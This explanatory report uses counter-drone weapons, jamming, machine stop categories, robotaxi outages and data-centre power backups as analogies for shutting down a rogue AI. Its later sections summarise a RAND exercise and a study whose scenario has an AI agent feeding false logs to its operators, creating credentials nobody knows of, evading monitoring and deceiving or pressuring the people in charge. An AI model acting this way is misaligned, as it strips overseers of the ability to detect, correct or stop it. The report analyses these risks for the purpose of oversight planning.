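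Ross hopes to get better figures from a year-long pilot that Congress ordered. On 5 October 2026 the Pentagon named four weapons for it: the Leonidas microwave weapon and three lasers, from AeroVironment, Kord and Boeing. Service members, who would normally have help from manufacturers' staff, will run and maintain them at US bases. Ross wants to know how much power each weapon uses over the year, and on how many days it is fully working or needs repair. He also wants crews to learn to use the weapons without closing the airspace over a base. The airspace around El Paso was closed after a laser firing in February.

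The military has left several practical details open. Scher's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* named five bases in May 2026, but in August Ross gave reporters a list of four, one of them new. The October announcement did not give the number of weapons, their locations or the budget.

Ross told DefenseScoop that the military had already "proven that the science works" and now had to learn how to use the weapons in practice. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* also reports that he plans a competition at Yuma in December 2026, open to newer companies, and wants successful weapons to receive purchase orders immediately. A competition run by the buyer should be a better test than a manufacturer's demonstration, provided the Pentagon publishes the results. The pilot should produce good data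 on repairs and electricity. It will probably reveal less about how well the weapons work against an enemy who has studied them, because a base in Missouri or North Dakota is unlikely to face one.

### From drones to AI hardware

One advantage of microwave weapons does carry over to AI. They don't need the target to obey a command or rely on a link that the defender can cut, and unlike jamming, their effect doesn't depend on how the target's software responds to a lost signal. In principle, they could stop a computer running a self-hosted model even if its owner ignored every order to switch it off. Epirus advertises its technology as effective against "a range of electronic threats beyond just drones", but all the tests described here used drones, not servers or AI chips.

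The short range of microwave weapons is a bigger problem against AI systems than against drones. An attacking drone flies towards the defender through open air, where a crew can see it and aim. The computers running an AI system are indoors, possibly in another country, and somebody has to find the building. Authorities who could park a microwave weapon outside it could usually disconnect the electricity or send people in instead. Either would be more selective than a beam, which might also disrupt the neighbours' equipment. The weapon would be most useful where the occupants had their own power supply and kept everyone out by force, which is a much narrower case than rogue AI in general.

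The drone results also don't show how much energy would reach a computer inside a building. A small drone can carry only light shielding, whereas a building has walls, its servers sit in metal cases, and its owner can add protection without worrying about weight. But a data centre is full of the long cables that CISA warns about. Only tests on buildings and servers could show whether the shielding or the cables would matter more.

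Even a successful microwave shot might only make a server restart. Stopping the server for good would take permanent damage, and the published tests do not separate permanent damage from temporary malfunctions. The AI model could also be running on other machines far outside the beam. RAND, a US research institute, excluded microwave attack from the options it considered for stopping a rogue AI worldwide.

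The drone results apply most directly to AI systems that move around in the open, such as a drone that chooses its own route or a robot with its model on board. Like the drones in the tests, these machines can come within range, and many are too small to carry heavy protection. An autonomous drone would fall like any other drone, while a wheeled robot that lost its computer might stop or keep rolling, depending on how its motors and brakes were designed to respond.

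## Identifying the target and limiting harm to others

At Camp Atterbury and White Sands, the operators knew that every drone was a target. Anyone defending a real site first has to work out what an object is (identification) and who is responsible for it (attribution), then stop it without harming other people. In February 2026, US agencies had trouble with all three within about two weeks near the Texas border with Mexico. They were using lasers, but the failures were in identifying targets and coordinating between agencies, which crews using microwave weapons or jammers also have to do.

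### Two laser incidents in Texas

In early February, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff used a LOCUST laser borrowed from the Army to fire at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso. They had reason to expect drones. A Homeland Security official had told Congress that more than 27,000 drones were detected close to the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day (Texas Tribune, 2026).

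Accounts differ on what they fired at. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) says the target turned out to be Mylar balloons, the kind sold for parties. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cites one source who called it a balloon, and Scoles writes only that it might have been one. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser "did not hit a target", which could mean that the beam missed or that it hit something harmless.

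CBP had not coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for the safety of civil aircraft. Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, and said the closure would last ten days. It lifted the order after a few hours, but by then airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had taken other routes. The mayor heard about the closure only after the alert had gone out.

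Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said that the government had closed the airspace while it halted an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. Anonymous officials told reporters that the laser was the reason for the closure. Duffy later said that the closure had not been a mistake and that he didn't think poor communication had caused the problem.

On 25 February, soldiers used a LOCUST laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. CBP owned the drone and had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies called it a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace. No airliners were nearby. The FAA extended an existing flight restriction until 24 June but let medical and rescue flights through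 if they called ahead.

The first crew seems to have misidentified the object. The soldiers at Fort Hancock correctly identified a drone but didn't know whose it was. A better camera might have prevented the first mistake, and a shared list of the day's flights would probably have prevented the second.

In March the Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands. They fired it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic safety system would stop the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut off unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected the signal of a plane approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away. In April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

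The tests addressed the danger to passing aircraft. They did less to help identify targets, because a party balloon sends no signal for the safety system to detect. They also did not settle how the agencies had failed to coordinate. *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026) describes a New Mexico congressman who was still asking in June for an official report on that failure.

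The military kept using a laser at the border. In September, officials told CBS News that it had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity had fallen by 75 per cent. Those are the military's own figures, and two weeks is too short to show that the laser caused the fall.

### What a downed drone reveals about its operator

The Fort Hancock drone was easy to trace because it belonged to another government agency. The operator of a hostile drone won't come forward, so investigators depend on the aircraft, its radio signals and its flight path. The method of stopping the drone affects how much of this evidence they get.

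A jammed drone that lands intact offers the best chance of identifying its operator. Its memory may hold video and a record of where it took off, and its serial number may lead to a buyer. If the drone flies back to its starting point instead, it takes that evidence with it, although a team that can follow it may find the pilot. A drone that falls from a height may break up, and one carrying explosives may leave only fragments. Microwaves might erase the memory or leave it readable, and the published tests don't show which.

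The control link is also evidence, because receivers on the ground can locate the pilot, though only while the pilot is transmitting. Jamming may mask that signal, and a pilot whose drone has just crashed has good reason to switch off and leave. A defender who wants to catch the pilot may therefore prefer to let a camera drone fly on for a few minutes, which would be reckless if the drone might be carrying a bomb. A fibre-optic drone gives receivers no signal to locate, but it trails a cable that leads back towards its pilot.

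Even good evidence may identify only the drone's buyer, who could have since sold or lost it. Soldiers at the front can usually assume that an attacking drone belongs to the enemy, but police at an airport can assume little about the pilot, who could be a smuggler or a teenager.

### Interference with aircraft, ships and phones

Jamming can affect people far from the drone. *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), from the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, describes "self-protection jamming", which blocks satellite navigation around a site so that drones cannot find it. This can also affect aircraft, and ships in open water, up to several hundred kilometres away. On the ground, the effects reach dozens of kilometres at most, because hills, trees and buildings weaken the signal.

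Finland has had interference every day since January 2024. Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) traces it to Russian territory and links it to self-protection jamming. Latvia has had a similar rise, according to BB.lv's *GPS Interference in Latvia Decreases, but the Problem Remains Significant* (2026). The airline association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) has the broadest figures, which come from data recorded on board aircraft.

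| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports of GPS interference in Finland (Traficom) | 61 | 2,800 | 940 (January to April 2026) |
| Cases in Latvian airspace (BB.lv) | 26 | 820 | 510 (January to May 2026) |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights, airlines in IATA's programme (IATA) | 30.9 | 56.1 | 57.1 (2025, provisional) |

Finland changed its reporting criteria in May 2024, when interference had become so common that reporting every case gave the agency no new information, so its later figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region.

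These figures don't show how much of the interference came from drone defence. IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference, but they jam for several reasons. Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies GPS Jamming in the Baltic Sea Near Finland* cites a Finnish coast guard commander who linked the jamming to Russia defending its Baltic ports against Ukrainian strikes. Todd Humphreys, a specialist quoted in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), thinks interference from places far behind the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive.

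EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, points out that aircraft can fly safely without satellite navigation. They have other instruments, and air traffic controllers can guide them. But using these backups means more work for pilots and controllers, and some flights divert. False satellite signals can also shift an aircraft's clock or set off a warning that it is about to hit the ground, according to EASA (2026). The effects may outlast the jamming. IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

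Interference has also caused phone calls to drop or fail to connect along part of Finland's border with Russia. Emergency calls switch automatically to any network that still works. Finland also requires its mobile networks to keep running for at least two weeks without satellite timing, so the loss of satellite navigation has not disrupted the networks.

Counter-drone equipment can also interfere with aircraft when no enemy is involved. In early March 2025, aircraft near Reagan National Airport in Washington received ten false instructions to avoid a collision, and three broke off their landings. A month earlier, a collision near the airport had killed 67 people. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), an FAA briefing traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system. The FAA had approved the system within certain radio limits, but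 according to the briefing, the Secret Service exceeded those limits and switched the system on without notice.

Senator Ted Cruz also blamed the Navy and said the FAA had warned both agencies beforehand, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied involvement, as Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports. The letter asks whether the equipment was meant to detect drones or to stop them, so this may not have been jamming. Either way, a transmitter meant to make the area safer caused the danger.

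### Attribution in the RAND exercise

Responders to a cyberattack may have no aircraft to watch or wreckage to collect. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe how people handled that problem in Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025 and published the results that October. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

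In the first round, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were rogue AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that required a forceful response, including steps to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would have been hard to undo. Waiting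 for better evidence was also unattractive, because participants' fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

The exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take in a real attack, or whether it would succeed. Participants predictably wanted to know who the attacker was, since the designers had withheld that information in the first round and asked them how to respond to the uncertainty. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more useful, because it means governments can't prepare one plan for every serious cyberattack.

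Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre may make sense whether the attacker is China or a rogue AI, but "no-regret" is too generous a term for it, because customers lose their service for nothing if the data centre turns out not to be compromised.

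The participants expected their emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates of those effects. They wanted to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, but didn't know which were most at risk and doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. In two of the runs, some thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others replied that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

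### Computers that belong to uninvolved owners

A computer that carries out an attack often belongs to another victim. Human attackers routinely break into poorly protected machines and work from there, partly to hide their location, and a rogue AI could do the same. Investigators who traced the traffic would then reach, for example, a dental practice or a university whose staff had noticed nothing. They would have found a machine used in the attack but would not yet know who or what was controlling it.

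Switching off that machine may not affect the AI either. The AI model needs powerful chips, but an ordinary office computer can pass on its instructions. Disabling the office computer would block one route for the attack, and the model could use another. This would be like shooting down one of the drones that relay radio signals in Ukraine, except that the computer belongs to a bystander who may need it for work.

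The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on what else the machine does. A home user might lose an evening's work. A hospital could lose access to patient records and have to send ambulances elsewhere, and a factory might have to scrap whatever was on the production line. In a data centre, one physical machine may run programs for several customers, so a shutdown could cut off people whose only connection to the suspect is renting space on the same hardware.

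Mistaken shutdowns could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 1,000 computers out of a million are carrying an attack, and that a detection method catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 990 computers correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about ten of every eleven shutdowns would hit an uninvolved machine. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the target is rare. A crew watching for drones has the same problem if most of what it sees is birds and balloons.

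A mistake like the one at Fort Hancock could also happen with AI. Companies hire security testers to break into their own networks, and some of that testing now uses AI agents. An outsider could mistake an authorised test for a rogue AI. As with the CBP drone, a call to the right office would reveal the mistake, even though closer study of the target might not.

Shutting down a computer can destroy evidence, as crashing a drone can. Some traces of an intruder exist only in working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. Disconnecting the network cable usually preserves that memory, at least until the machine restarts, and stops the machine from attacking others.

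The owner of a machine is often in the best position to shut it down without harming others. A hospital's own technicians know which machines keep patients alive and which can be unplugged. Owners also hold records that investigators need, and participants in the RAND exercise recognised that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. But contacting thousands of owners requires working phones or email, and the attack would continue in the meantime. In one of the four runs, participants pointed out that a rogue AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have already compromised much of the telephone and data network.

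## What a machine should do when its link, sensors or power fail

A machine cut off from its operator can be dangerous, because it still has its speed, its weight and whatever it is carrying. What happens next depends on how its makers prepared for the loss. Makers of civil drones, factory robots and driverless cars have all had to plan for this, and some of their plans have failed in public.

### What civil drones do

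None of a civil drone's usual responses to a lost control link is right in every situation. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Landing at once ends the flight quickly, but the drone may come down on a motorway. Flying back brings the drone down in a place the pilot chose, but it must be able to determine its position, and many jammers block satellite navigation along with the control link.

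European Union rules (2025) require manufacturers to plan for a lost link. Class C1 drones, most of which weigh less than 900 grams, must have a "reliable and predictable method" of recovering the link and, if that fails, must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. The manufacturer chooses the method and must describe it in the instructions. For the smallest class, under 250 grams, the rules require the description but no particular method.

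A C1 drone must also warn its pilot when the battery is low and when its navigation is no longer good enough to check for restricted airspace. The battery warning should give the pilot time to land safely, but a pilot whose link is jammed may not receive it or be able to act on it. If the link and the battery fail together, the outcome depends on the drone's own software.

The planned response matters even more when the pilot can't see the drone. The main US rule for such flights was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

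Aviation rules only help with drones whose makers follow them, and the makers of attack drones have little reason to.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it stops but keeps its power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies these categories to the company's robot arms.

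Removing power at once can leave a heavy part coasting. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop and tells users in its manual to keep people away until the part stops moving. A controlled stop uses the motors to slow the machine, so it needs power until the movement ends.

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1 and must override everything else the machine is doing. The power can't stay on after the stop, presumably because a fault or a stray command could then set the machine moving again. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

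The standard was written for machinery, not for road vehicles or aircraft, but the same three choices are useful for thinking about both.

| Machine | Remove power at once | Stop under control, then remove power | Stop and keep power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Stops quickly if its brakes engage without power; may drop its load | Slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Holds its position and its load, but could move again |
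| Moving car | Coasts in traffic, possibly with less help for steering and braking | Brakes or pulls over, then switches off | Waits where it is and can still move out of the way |
| Four-rotor drone in flight | Falls | Lands, then stops its motors | Hovers until the battery runs low |

A controlled stop usually suits a robot arm best. If the arm's control system is faulty, a stop that relies on it may fail, so it is better to cut the power. A car also needs a controlled stop, and where it stops matters as much as the braking, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction rather than at the kerb can block an ambulance. A drone in flight has to land to reach a lasting safe state. Cutting its power makes sense when a fall would do less harm than letting it fly on, for example if it is over an empty field and heading for a crowd.

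A jammed drone can still make a controlled stop, but not if a microwave weapon has disabled its electronics. Cutting a machine's power from outside also causes an immediate, uncontrolled stop unless the machine has enough stored energy to finish a controlled one.

### A stop command or a permission signal

An operator can stop a machine remotely in two ways. A machine that uses a stop command runs until it receives one, while a machine that uses a permission signal runs only while it keeps receiving regular messages that allow it to continue. Many lawnmowers have a mechanical version of the second design, a bar on the handle that the user must hold down to keep the blade turning.

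Jamming can block a stop command and leave a dangerous machine running. A machine that runs only while it receives a permission signal will stop when jammed, even if it was working properly, because it can't distinguish a jammed signal from one the operator has withdrawn. An unnecessary stop is often less serious than a failure to stop, but not for a machine that keeps a patient alive. This design also lets anyone with a jammer stop the machine, including people who should have no control over it.

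The designer must choose how long the machine will wait for a missing signal. Suppose a car receives permission to keep driving once a second, and one message in a hundred fails to arrive by chance. If the car stopped after a single missed message, it would make about 36 needless stops an hour. If it waited for three misses in a row, it would make one about every 280 hours, but at 50 kilometres an hour it would travel some 40 metres before it began to brake. A fleet of 800 such cars would still make about three needless stops an hour. The real number would probably be higher, because signals tend to drop out several at a time, as in a tunnel.

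Losing a permission signal causes a physical-layer shutdown if the signal holds a power switch closed, because the machine then loses power without its software having to do anything. If the software checks for the signal instead, the stop depends on the software working as intended, as a drone's automatic landing does. Some proposals for AI chips use expiring permissions of this kind.

### The San Francisco power failure

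On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driverless taxis all over the city, designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for the answer, which served as something like a permission signal.

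Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble at dark junctions for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, it said, requests rose well above normal, remote staff took longer to respond, and some cars waited at the junctions. At about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

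The cars were running on their own batteries, and Waymo reported no fault in their sensors. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the power failure also knocked out mobile networks, which might have cut some cars off from the remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog of requests. If that is right, most of the waiting cars could still communicate, but too few staff were available to answer them.

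Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only an expert review could show whether a car had needed help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary must be the number of stops rather than cars.

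Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. A minority of cars caused trouble by stopping in the wrong places, and the city's account mostly covers those cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third was in firefighters' way when they reached the substation where the power failure had begun. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, once for 41 minutes.

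Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. So the hotline the city used to report stuck cars was overloaded, as were the remote staff who were supposed to free them. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

Waymo knew of two instances in which emergency crews had to move its cars themselves, while the city documented at least four and thinks the true number was higher because its workers had more urgent work than filing reports. The city also concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure. Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker was responsible for.

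Stopped cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended its service, and the largest number of reports came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm. A remote worker or someone on the spot still had to respond before a stopped car could move, and the cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that somebody might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

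Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at a dark junction, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening and relied on the same staff. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described the episode to Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management. That seems fair, because Waymo could have foreseen that a large power failure would produce many requests for confirmation at once.

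Waymo now alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a power failure, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company saw no remaining safety issue for the regulator to address. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size.

### When the link or the battery failed

A failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan was closer to a jammed link. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on main roads, including elevated ones. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, puts the number at 80 to 100. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. Several drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. One passenger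 was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the emergency button brought no effective help.

The cause is less certain than that account suggests. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. It said police had given only a preliminary finding of a system failure and had reported no injuries. One passenger said that customer service had blamed a network fault. If the cars did lose their link, they stopped as their designers intended, and other drivers ran into them because they had stopped on a fast road.

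China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require a car's own system to find a reasonable way to handle the situation when communications are unstable or remote help fails, instead of leaving it to remote staff. Waymo's changes also make its cars less dependent on an answer from outside.

These safety measures are sensible, but they also make cutting a machine's link a less reliable way to stop it. A car that can handle a lost connection may pull over, or it may continue to its destination. Armies in Ukraine made drones less dependent on their links so they could get past jammers, and carmakers are doing something similar to keep traffic moving. Authorities who wanted a lost link to stop a car would have to require that response explicitly.

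A stopped machine can keep its power on only until its battery runs out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday traffic trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery while they waited. Before that, they could have moved as soon as the road cleared. Afterwards they needed tow trucks, which had to get through the same traffic.

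### When a sensor gives false readings

A machine can easily detect a lost link because messages stop arriving, but a disturbed sensor may keep producing readings that look normal, in which case nothing triggers the machine's safe state. Researchers have tested lidar, cameras and satellite navigation, and found that interference can stop a sensor's readings or make them wrong.

Lidar measures distances with laser light, and many driverless cars use it to detect obstacles. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) exposed five commercial lidars to electromagnetic interference. Depending on the test, the interference removed real points from the lidar's picture, added false ones or switched the device off. A car can be programmed to stop when its lidar switches off. False points might make it brake for an obstacle that isn't there, which resembles a safe response, but missing points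 might let it drive into a real obstacle.

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with cameras. Interference put false bands across the image, and a single band could make recognition software miss a person or report an object that did not exist. The effect worked only within about 30 centimetres of the camera. The researchers measured what the software recognised, not how a vehicle would have driven as a result.

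*Drift with Devil* (2020), by Shen, Won and colleagues, comes closer to showing how a whole car behaves. It examined software that works out a car's position by combining satellite navigation with lidar and motion sensors, which should make a false satellite signal less harmful. In most of the tests, false signals still shifted the calculated position far enough to send the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. The car kept driving on the wrong position instead of stopping. The tests used recorded drives and simulations, so they do not show how often this would happen in traffic.

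A small drone with corrupted motion sensors soon falls, as the defender intended, but a car or wheeled robot can keep driving a long way on false sensor readings. Interfering with its sensors could therefore make a machine dangerous when it had only been unwanted.

Designers can reduce the risk by comparing sensors that work in different ways and stopping the machine when their readings differ by more than a set limit. That limit must allow for rain, dirt and ordinary errors, or the machine will keep stopping needlessly, like the car that brakes after one missed message. But a false reading within the limit will not trigger a stop.

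## Cutting power and network connections at a data centre

Unlike a vehicle, a data centre stays at one address and can't roll into traffic when its power fails. A rogue AI confined to one known building is therefore the easiest case for a physical shutdown. Even so, cutting the building off from the electrical grid would probably leave the computers running, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. Colgan and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that US authorities could not lawfully cut the building off fast enough. A cooperative operator can usually stop the system sooner and with less harm to other customers.

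### Six steps, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps. They put disconnecting from the grid last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts or access keys that no person knows about |
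| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
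| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Weaknesses have already appeared in the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents being tested may be able to evade monitoring, and cases where agents obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm loses control of a cyber agent, and several steps in the response could fail together. The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list to revoke. The firm's leased machines are in a colocation centre, which houses equipment for many firms.

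Nobody would cut power at the grid unless the earlier steps had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the AI has compromised the systems meant to stop it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could easily coincide, since a capable AI could cause them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

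The same argument limits the value of a power cut. An AI that could defeat the five earlier steps might also be able to move to other computers before anyone reached the sixth. Cutting the power helps only if the AI has survived the earlier steps but cannot move to computers outside the data centre. Colgan and colleagues call this a middle-range scenario, and the range may be narrow. However, even a fairly ordinary system could reach the last step if a company delayed for commercial reasons.

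### Why a lawful order would be slow

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut an AI system's power. Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The rules were also not written for a computing facility whose activity could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late.

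The study identifies five problems that could defeat an order to cut power, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Knowing which building houses the hardware solves the first of these, but the other two remain.

This finding applies to lawful action in the United States against a moderately dangerous system. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A utility can physically disconnect a customer, but nobody has clear authority to order it to do so within minutes because of what the customer's software is doing. If companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best.

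The US government uses emergency powers over data centres' electricity to manage power shortages. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, another emergency order allowed a distributor to direct "large-load customers" to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures took demand off the grid but left the computers on, so they would not stop an AI.

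PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other mid-Atlantic states, wanted to cut off new data centres of 50 megawatts or more first in a shortage, unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Federal regulators rejected a plan of this kind in October, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*. The rule would have given grid operators practice in disconnecting data centres. It would also have favoured sites that could run without the grid, much as jamming favoured drones that could fly without a radio link.

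### What takes over when the grid supply stops

Data centres have equipment that protects their computers against even very short losses of power. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes this equipment in its *Incident Review* of a 2024 disturbance in Virginia.

An uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly when the grid voltage drops. Most use batteries, either in large units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment or in small units of 3 or 4 kilowatts inside the server racks. The batteries cover brief disturbances or carry the load until a generator starts. Another design stores energy in a heavy spinning flywheel, which keeps the electricity flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

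Standby generators then power the site until they run out of fuel or break down. Manufacturers rate them for limited hours of use because they assume the grid will return. The cooling equipment also needs power, since the computers would overheat without cooling.

Backup power starts automatically, whether a storm or a government order has cut the supply, so the computers can stay on without the operator defying the authorities. To shut them down, someone would also have to switch off the backup, which usually requires the cooperation of people at the site.

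### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and three times between July 2024 and July 2026, many of them switched to backup power at once. The first and latest of these events each began with a fault on a single power line.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester on a high-voltage line failed. Automatic equipment at the two ends of the line tried repeatedly to restore it, causing six voltage drops within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. The data centres' own controls disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites at 60.

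Many of the sites had controls that counted the voltage drops. Typically, three drops within a minute switch a data centre to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return to the grid for hours.

A similar event on 17 February 2025 also moved about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM. The third, on 22 July 2026, was much larger. It began at 7.56 am, when part of a power line near Ashburn pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused it to overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, the most PJM has experienced. The accompanying findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility, divide it into two waves. When the first 2,970 megawatts suddenly dropped off the grid, the voltage rose, which caused other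 data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. The waves add up to slightly more than the reported total, but Dominion calls its findings preliminary. Early accounts of about 3 gigawatts, such as *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026), are close to the first wave alone.

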